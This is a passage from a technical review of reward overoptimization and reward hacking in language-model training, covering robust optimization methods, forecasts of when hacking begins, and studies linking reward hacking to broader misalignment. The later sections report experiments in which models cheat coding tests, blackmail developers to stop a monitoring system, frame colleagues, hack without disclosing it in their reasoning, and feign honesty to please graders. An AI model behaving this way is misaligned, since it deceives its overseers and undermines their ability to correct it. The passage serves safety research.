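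With $\delta=0.4$ in the three-response example, the threshold is 0.7, so the regret method gives response B a probability of $(0.8-0.7)/0.4=0.25$, C 0.75 and A zero. Standard DRO maximizes the proxy reward minus $0.4\max_y\pi(y)$, which splits the probability equally between B and C. The true reward is 0.20 under the regret method, 0.40 under standard DRO and 0.53 under the reference policy. Even with $\delta$ raised to the actual error of 1, the regret method puts 57% of the probability on C, and standard DRO puts a third there. Neither method exceeds 0.43, the value of the uniform policy, at any $\delta$, because the $\ell_1$ bound doesn't depend on which responses are likely under the reference policy. For a language model, a uniform distribution over all possible strings would produce gibberish.

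The bound on root-mean-square error does take the reference policy into account, and it makes the contrast much greater:

| | Probability of C | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ bound of 0.4, standard DRO | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| $\ell_1$ bound of 0.4, regret | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Root-mean-square bound of 0.01, standard DRO | 0.007 | 0.79 |
| Root-mean-square bound of 0.01, regret | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The regret method puts so much probability on C because the set is symmetric. If C could be overrated by 1, it could also be underrated by 1 and be worth 2. Always choosing B would then lose 1.2 compared with choosing C. Putting 60% on C limits the regret to 0.48 in both cases. Standard DRO ignores the case where C is underrated, because a higher value for C doesn't lower the reward of a policy that avoids it. If a developer knew that no response is worth more than 1, the regret method would put only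 20% on C.

Wang and colleagues prove that their regret method earns at least as much true reward as standard DRO under the $\ell_1$ bound, provided that the proxy ranks every response correctly. But under that condition, ordinary optimization would do best, since the top-scoring response is the best one. The theorem therefore shows that the regret method loses less true reward than standard DRO when no protection is needed. It loses less because it relies more on the proxy's ranking, and this reliance does more harm when the ranking is wrong at the top, as in the example.

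They also compare guarantees based on coverage. For standard DRO, the bound on lost true reward depends on the largest ratio between a response's probability under the best policy and its probability under the data distribution. For the regret method, the bound depends on how much the best policy differs from its plausible rivals, so it can be tighter if the rivals are similar to the best policy and much looser if they are not. In the three-response example, with the reference policy as the data distribution, a bound of 0.0001 on mean absolute error guarantees that standard DRO loses at most 0.002. Because always choosing C is one of the plausible rivals, the same error bound guarantees only that the regret method loses at most 2, which is useless.

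### A bonus for rare, high-scoring responses

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues turn the regret formula into a change to the training reward. Differentiating the formula shows that the response with the highest $\hat r(y)-\delta\pi(y)$ should receive a bonus of $\delta$. In the three-response example with $\delta=0.4$, this index starts at 0.14 for A, 0.76 for B and 1.00 for C. Training therefore treats C's reward as 1.4, and B receives the bonus only once C's probability exceeds B's by more than 0.5. This bonus is the opposite of the penalty that Yu and colleagues subtract from unusual responses in best-of-n.

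In practice, the method uses only the 16 responses sampled for each prompt, which probably don't include the response with the highest index overall. A "soft" version therefore spreads the bonus across the sample, giving more to responses with a high index. It also increases $\delta$ in proportion to the KL divergence from the initial policy. The stated justification is the inequality for the KL penalty above, but that inequality supports this rule only if the exponential average of the error is moderate, and the average depends on the rare errors that nobody has measured.

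The experiment used a Qwen policy with 0.5 billion parameters. The proxy was an OpenAssistant reward model with 184 million parameters, fine-tuned on 20,000 comparisons that the gold reward model had labelled. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of held-out pairs. Every method ran for 300 updates without a KL penalty, with five random seeds. The table gives each method's highest gold reward, along with the proxy reward and KL divergence at that point. Both rewards are gains over the initial policy.

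| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at peak | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, soft bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

The full method did best, but giving the bonus to a single response, which follows the theory most directly, did worse than plain GRPO. The improvement therefore depended on the softer bonus and the growing budget. According to the paper's appendix, standard DRO had a fixed budget, so the choice between regret and value does not fully explain the difference between 1.43 and 0.79.

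Wang and colleagues attribute standard DRO's weak result to excessive pessimism, but an overly pessimistic method should have moved the policy less. At its peak, the DRO policy had moved as far from the initial policy as the best regret policy had, and had gained as much proxy reward. A penalty on the most likely response may instead have pushed the policy towards unusual responses of lower quality, much as the $\ell_1$ bound favours the uniform policy in the example.

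Besides producing the final scores, the gold model helped to set the initial budget and scored the validation prompts that the researchers used to tune the remaining settings. Only someone with a gold model can see a peak, so a developer without one would need another way to decide when to stop.

Two further experiments varied the quality of the proxy. A version without fine-tuning agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs, and overoptimization was more severe. A larger proxy agreed on 95.2%, and the methods gave similar results. Across the three proxies, ranking accuracy indicated how useful it was to protect against overoptimization, though the accuracies varied widely and one proxy was a different size.

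### How large to make the set

The guarantees hold only if the true reward lies in the set, so the choice of $\delta$ matters as much as the choice of penalty. The table shows what happens in the three-response example when the estimate of $\delta$ is wrong. It uses the bound on root-mean-square error, for which the correct $\delta$ is 0.01.

| $\delta$ | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
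| Probability of C | 1 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| True reward | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Overestimating the error tenfold does the policy little harm, but underestimating it fivefold ruins it. As with the correlation, 1,000 labelled samples would probably not include C, and the estimated error would then be zero. If C appeared once, the estimate would be about 0.03, three times too high, and the policy would do well.

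None of the methods solves this. In their main tests, Jin and colleagues use the same two radii for mathematics and coding. Wang and colleagues get their initial estimate by comparing the proxy with the gold model on a small set of responses. A developer could use human ratings in place of the gold model, but with the same risk of missing rare errors. Their standard fixed budget corresponds to a total error of 2.5 times the number of possible responses, and the worst case may place all of that error on a single response. This barely restricts what the true reward might be, so the budget works more like an ordinary tuning parameter.

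Ono and colleagues sized the set relative to each batch of responses, so that a fixed share of the responses always counts as unreliable. This needs no labels, but the share stays the same however accurate the reward model is. They chose the share using the gold model's scores for the final policy.

Liu and colleagues consider all true rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy under the reference policy. They suggest estimating the correlation from labelled samples and using the lower end of a confidence interval, or minimizing the worst regret over all possible correlations, but they leave both to future work. They tried nine correlations from 0.1 to 0.9 in each of four environments, and 23 of the 36 settings led to policies worse than the reference policy. The best correlation was 0.4 for traffic and tomato watering, 0.7 for the pandemic task and 0.8 for glucose control. A smaller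 value is not always safer, even though it makes the set more pessimistic. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, every value below 0.7 led to reward hacking.

### Worst-case value as a forecast

Most of this work uses robust error to train a better policy. Testing whether it predicts harm would require computing it for several reward models or policies and checking whether those with the worst values led to the most harm. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists identifying the conditions under which optimizing a proxy stays safe among the field's most important open problems.

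Liu and colleagues list each policy's worst-case value next to its true reward, which allows a partial test of the measure. In their main comparison, 16 policies from different methods and environments all had a worst-case value below that of the reference policy. Only one of them earned less true reward, so the measure would have given a false warning of reward hacking for the other 15. In traffic, for example, a policy trained with the chi-squared penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues had a worst-case value of about −19,600 standard deviations, but its true reward had risen by 17. A few situations that the reference policy almost never reaches can dominate the estimated divergence and hence the worst-case value.

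A measure can rank policies correctly even when its absolute values are far too low. The table gives, for each method, the Spearman correlation between worst-case value and true reward across the nine settings, calculated from the published results.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing the worst-case value | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
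| Chi-squared penalty | −0.20 | 0.14 | −0.27 | 0.37 |

Among the policies trained to maximize worst-case value, the run with the highest value had the best or second-best true reward in every environment. A developer could therefore use worst-case value to choose a run without access to the true reward. But worst-case value was also the training objective for these runs, so a low value may simply mean that training failed. Each run's value was also calculated using the correlation assumed for that run, so the nine values do not measure quite the same thing.

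For the policies trained with the chi-squared penalty, the worst-case value was a poor predictor of the true reward. In traffic, the only two runs that ended below the reference policy had the two best worst-case values of the nine. (Two values in the published table lack the minus sign that the formula requires, but the correlation between worst-case value and true reward is −0.20 with or without it.) These policies differed less from one another, which makes them harder to rank. Even so, a useful measure of danger should also work for policies that were not trained to optimize it.

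Ono and colleagues come closer to a prediction, for single responses instead of whole reward models. Since policy gradient training favours responses that score above average, they ask how much the reward model's final weights would have to change before a response moved to the other side of the average for its group of samples. If $A$ is the response's score minus the group average, and $\bar h$ the group's average summary vector, the smallest such change has length

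$$\frac{|A|}{\|h(x,y)-\bar h\|}.$$

A response with $A=0.3$ at a distance of 3 from the group average has a radius of 0.1. One with $A=0.1$ at a distance of 0.5 has a radius of 0.2, so its advantage is more secure despite being smaller. Training multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\text{radius}$. With $\epsilon=0.15$, the second response keeps a quarter of its advantage, while the first gets a weight of −0.5, so training lowers its probability instead of raising it.

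On summaries from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the radius had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the sign survived random changes to the whole reward model, and 0.67 for random changes to the input. Both figures measure stability, and a stable score can be wrong. More relevantly, the proxy and the gold model agreed on the sign more often for responses with a larger radius. This is partly expected, because a response that scores close to the average is easy to misjudge and also has a small radius. The radius may miss errors that the reward model makes with a large margin.

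For that policy, reweighting responses by this radius raised the share of summaries that the gold model ranked above human-written ones to 60%, from 21% with GRPO without the standard scaling of advantages. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the share rose only from 90% to 91%, and for a 1.5-billion-parameter one, the two methods gave about the same share. With reweighting, the proxy's advantages also had the wrong sign less often during training. However, the gold reward collapsed under both methods when the KL penalty was very weak, so reweighting did not remove the need to limit how far the policy moves.

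## Forecasting reward hacking in coding runs, and its link to safety failures

*SimHack* presents a method for forecasting, before a training run starts, when reward hacking will take over. The reward in its experiments is a flawed automatic test of computer code, so the results apply to learned reward models only by analogy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the analogy some support by treating both automatic tests and learned reward models as imperfect stand-ins for what developers want. A flawed test is also convenient for research because a stricter hidden test can supply the true reward without a gold reward model.

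### Two ways to earn the same reward

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, who developed the method, trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on nearly 1,000 programming problems. A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed either a thorough hidden test or a weaker check with a planted loophole. The loophole let a model interfere with the check in one version of the task, and pass the check by fitting only the examples in the prompt in the other.

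A successful hack thus earns as much as a correct solution. If the true reward gives the 3 points only for passing the hidden test, the reward's error is 3 on every successful hack, and on-policy error is about three times the hacking rate. It is not exactly three times because the researchers also count failed attempts to interfere with the check as hacks, and some honest but wrong programs pass the check. The hacking rate before training is therefore a rough measure of on-policy error before optimization.

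The forecast target is the onset of hacking, the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. If a run never reaches half, its last step counts as the onset.

### How the simulator works

For each prompt, the simulator stores only the probabilities that a response is correct, a hack or something else, and does not model the language model's parameters. For the loophole that lets a model interfere with the check, the researchers estimated the starting values from 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, about a million in all. Labelling that many responses is practical only because a program does it. A hack as rare as response C in the three-response example, with a probability of 0.0001, would appear about 100 times in a sample of this size.

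At each simulated step, the simulator randomly draws outcomes $B_t$ for the prompts that the training schedule uses next. It then updates its table of probabilities $S_t$:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Here $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, while $\beta$ adds changes that don't depend on how common a behaviour already is.

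The actual program applies this rule to log-odds, which keeps the probabilities valid. Each prompt has one log-odds value for correct answers and one for hacks, both relative to other responses. Training adds an offset $\Delta$ to these values:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \rho_t M_{t+1}, \qquad M_{t+1} = \kappa M_t + (1-\kappa)\,(A_t\odot\Delta_t + b_t).$$

The factor $\rho_t$ follows the learning rate, and $M$ is a running average that smooths the changes. The simulator computes $A_t$ and $b_t$ from the outcomes it has just drawn. As in GRPO, it weights each correct or hacking response by how many standard deviations its reward lies from the mean for its prompt. Fitted coefficients determine how far reinforcing a behaviour on one prompt spreads it to other prompts.

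Suppose that a policy initially hacks 1% of the time. Raising the log-odds of hacking by 2 increases the rate to 7%, and raising them by 5 increases it to 60%. Hacking can therefore look rare for much of a run and then quickly become common, even if its log-odds rise steadily.

The researchers fit the coefficients to a few real training runs, called reference runs, choosing the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. They can then simulate a different training recipe, which is a combination of initial policy, prompt order and training settings. Because the outcomes are random, repeated simulations give a range of onset times.

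### Forecasts for eight training recipes

The full dataset contains 325 training runs across 33 recipes and took about 9,000 GPU-hours. For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then forecast the onset for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model, using 100 simulations of each.

They had ten real runs of every target recipe. They repeatedly split these into two groups of five, using one group to predict the other as a benchmark for the simulator:

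| Prediction from | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes | Loss for early onsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 | 0.079 |
| Five real runs of the target recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 | 0.083 |

The simulator did better than real runs because onset varies widely between runs of the same recipe. The median of five runs is a noisy estimate, whereas 100 simulations average out most of the randomness. The simulator also needed little compute, with its ten reference runs taking about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model.

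One of the eight recipes had a lower learning rate, and both methods predicted its onset with zero error, probably because no run reached the threshold. Without that recipe, the average errors rise to 12.9% and 26.9%. With only eight recipes, a rank correlation of 0.85 also has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.35 to 0.97.

The last column of the table scores forecasts of the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, and penalizes them more for being too late than too early. A developer who wants to stop before hacking takes over may care more about this score than about the median. On it, the simulator was barely better than five real runs, and it did worse on three of the seven informative recipes.

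The researchers also used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems. They picked four promising orders from its forecasts and compared them with four standard ones in real training. With the chosen orders, hacking began 96.6% later on average, and the policies solved slightly more problems legitimately before then. Across all eight orders, the predicted and actual onset of hacking had a rank correlation of 0.79.

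These forecasts require a program that recognizes the hacks, so the simulator cannot predict a hack that nobody has thought to detect. The target recipes must also draw on the same problems as the reference runs. Forecasting is harder with a learned reward model, because labelling a million responses would need a gold model or a very large number of human judgments.

### Why the initial hacking rate did not settle the onset

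All eight target recipes started from the same policy, so they had the same initial hacking rate. That rate could not be used to rank them by onset, even though their onsets differed greatly. Across different policies, a higher initial rate sometimes went with a later onset.

More samples per prompt made hacking start earlier. Training can reinforce a hack only after the policy has produced one, and more samples make that more likely. If a policy hacks 1% of the time, there is a 15% chance of at least one hack in 16 samples and a 47% chance in 64. A higher learning rate also sped up hacking, and starting with easy problems sped it up compared with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones for later, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

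The reward formula shows how strong such competition can be. Ignoring the points for compiling, let $q$ be the share of responses that earn the 3 points, honestly or by hacking. GRPO gives each of them an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. If 1% of responses are hacks and another 80% are correct, the advantage of a hack is 0.48. If only 10% are correct, it is 2.84. Two policies with the same initial hacking rate can therefore learn to hack at very different speeds.

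The most common errors were not always the ones that spread. With the loophole based on visible examples, many responses that passed the weak check were genuine but faulty attempts. Deliberate shortcuts were much rarer at first but came to dominate during training. On-policy error measured before optimization counts both kinds equally.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), which *SimHack* cites as work by Li, reports a closer link between initial rate and onset. Prime Intellect, an AI company, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest while secretly rewarding it for using a particular word. Each run rewarded a different word:

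| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half of the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

The initial rate ranks all six words correctly. For "forgotten" and "midnight", the times match a rule in which the odds of using the word double every three steps. The same rule predicts about 25 steps for "copper" and 28 for "Tuesday", but both took far longer. This is probably because each step used a batch of 128, so a word as rare as "Tuesday" would initially appear only about once every five steps. The exact initial rates of the rarest words are also doubtful, because the percentages match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories.

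The two studies differ mainly in what they varied. The word experiment kept the policy, the prompt and the training settings the same, so its runs differed mainly in their initial rate. *SimHack* also kept the policy fixed in its main test, but varied the recipe.

Prime Intellect also found that the initial rate alone does not predict how quickly hacking spreads when other conditions change. In another experiment, it kept the prompt and the reward for the word "silver" the same but varied how it scored the visible writing task. Half of the responses contained the word after 38 steps when the visible task was nearly impossible, 47 when the model could already do it perfectly, and 77 when the model could steadily improve at it. Hacking was slowest in the last case, where honest improvement offered a competing way to gain reward.

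Reward variance gave no early warning of hacking in these runs. The variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the point where hacking rose sharply. This is nearly guaranteed, because the variance of a yes-or-no reward is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of responses that earn it, and this is largest when $p$ is one half.

### From reward hacking to other misaligned behaviour

A policy that games its tests may also start to behave badly in situations unrelated to coding. To study this, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 24 steps on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompts included hints about how to get around the tests.

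They then measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from an automated auditor that probed the model in long conversations for problems such as deception and cooperation with misuse. The other two came from staged scenarios: one where the model could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a monitoring system, and one where it could frame a colleague to gain more influence.

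Misalignment rose as the policies learned to hack, and runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise. Within this experiment, then, a growing on-policy error came with a wider safety failure. But the hacking rate did not determine how serious that failure was. By the end of training, the hacking policies cheated in nearly 100% of responses, yet their final misalignment scores depended on how the researchers had presented hacking to them:

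| Preparation or prompt | Final misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Hints about the hacks only | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Documents describing hacking as acceptable, before the coding runs | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| A statement in the coding prompt that hacking is acceptable | close to policies that never learned to hack |

The last approach is called inoculation prompting. It may work because a policy that hacks with permission is following instructions, so training doesn't reinforce a general willingness to break rules. The other change that prevented the spread was repairing the tests, so the policy never learned to hack.

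The synthetic documents were meant to have the same effect as the prompt. After the model was trained on about 56,000 of them, its responses described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But once it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and bad behaviour. A model's statements about hacking can therefore be a poor predictor of how learning to hack will affect it.

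Part of the higher score existed before the coding runs, mostly in the monitoring scenario, but the difference remained when the researchers left that scenario out. The difference also doesn't seem to result from more practice at hacking, although the prepared model started to hack sooner. Once every response to a prompt is a hack, all the responses earn the same reward, and the policy stops learning from them. Misalignment stayed flat after that.

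Results are less consistent in other models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained OLMo and GPT-OSS models at the UK AI Security Institute. When the prompts described the hacks, all four models learned to use them under most training settings. But their misalignment scores stayed low, reaching at most 6.4% in the runs the researchers singled out as worst.

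Scores were higher for some models that had learned about the hacks from synthetic documents instead. The table shows the four runs with synthetic documents in which the model learned to hack.

| Model and seed | Misalignment score | Framed a colleague | Acted against monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| OLMo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
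| OLMo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Two runs with the same model and recipe but different seeds could differ by 26 percentage points in how often the model framed a colleague. In the run where it did so more often, the model acted against monitoring less often. The increase in the 7-billion-parameter model's overall score is also less certain, because the score drifted upwards even in a run without loopholes. When the researchers combined the documents with hints in the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned.

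The evidence on inoculation prompting is also mixed. In this study, asking the model to hack led to the highest average misalignment. But the low rates and wide error bars make that result hard to interpret, as acknowledged in a discussion of the work by Golechha and colleagues.

A KL penalty limits overoptimization in many of the experiments with reward models, but here it may also make hacking harder for a human reader to notice. With a stronger penalty, OLMo 32B more often hacked without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Golechha and colleagues speculate that such hacking is closer to a memorized habit, and that this could explain why it spread less to other behaviour.

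### Reward-seeking

A policy can also learn to represent its grader, the program or model that scores its responses, and act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. When the grader rewards what the developer intends, a reward-seeking policy behaves like one that follows the developer's intentions. On-policy error, the grader's error on a policy's own outputs, is then zero for both.

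To separate the two, the researchers changed what a model believed. They trained one copy on synthetic documents in which the grader prefers some feature $f$ and the developer prefers its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the copies produce $f$:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f) - R(\text{grader wants the opposite}).$$

The gap is positive when a policy follows the grader's preference and negative when it follows the developer's. The contrast between the two is necessary because a model told only about the grader's preference might infer that users share it.

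They applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. For neutral coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and the developer, changed comparatively little.

A second experiment used a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points. A test involving falsified reports gave a similar pattern. A late checkpoint could look honest in an evaluation just because it predicted that honesty would earn a high score.

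Training that rewards hacking also increased reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models to pass coding tests by cheating. On one matter of coding style, the average grader gap rose from 33 points for the original GPT-OSS 120B to 86 for Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had already noticed that the training seemed to affect GPT-OSS more deeply.

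But a model can hack without seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team's summary of the work, gives the example of a model that has learned one narrow trick and uses it without thinking about the grader. Conversely, a reward-seeking model may never hack if its tests have no loopholes.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. Training on documents may also change more than the intended belief. A small gap in a new model could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't change its belief. *Physics of RL* offers a possible reason for the growth. In its toy model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely because attending to the grader can help in every task, while a particular trick helps in only a few.

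### How equal hacking rates can lead to unequal harm

The formula for the KL-penalized optimum shows how training with the same reward can produce different side effects. Let $T(y)$ be 1 if a response shows some trait, such as deceiving the user, and 0 otherwise. The calculation that gave the reward variance earlier, with $\eta = 1/\beta$, now gives a covariance:

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}[T(y)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\big[T(y),\,\hat r(x,y)\big].$$

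A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in high-scoring responses, even if the reward does not depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls this hitchhiking and uses a similar equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its simulations, a trait spread or faded under the same reward function depending on whether it was positively or negatively correlated with the reward.

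Suppose two policies both hack in 1% of their responses before training, and every hack earns 1 point while everything else earns 0. In the first policy, 60% of the hacks also deceive the user, and in the second, 5% do. Optimization raises all hacks by the same factor, so these shares stay fixed. When both policies hack almost all the time, the first deceives the user in about 60% of its responses and the second in about 5%. If the true reward of every hack is 0, the two policies have the same on-policy error throughout training.

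This calculation covers only what a policy does on its training prompts. Framing a colleague never occurred in Jose and Stastny's coding runs, so it must have spread through associations the model already had. To test whether they could create such an association, they trained the model on documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialist ethics, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong. After the same coding runs, this model gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions much more often. Hacking without the documents hardly changed the model's answers, and the documents alone did not have the same effect.

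On-policy error can therefore show that a policy has learned to exploit its reward, but further harm also depends on what the policy associates with that exploitation. Developers have to test behaviour outside the training task to estimate that harm. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the grader gap could serve as a warning during training, but they have not yet tested this. Direct tests of behaviour can also fail. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, the AI developer Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not indicated such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for the behaviour and renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that reward misconduct.
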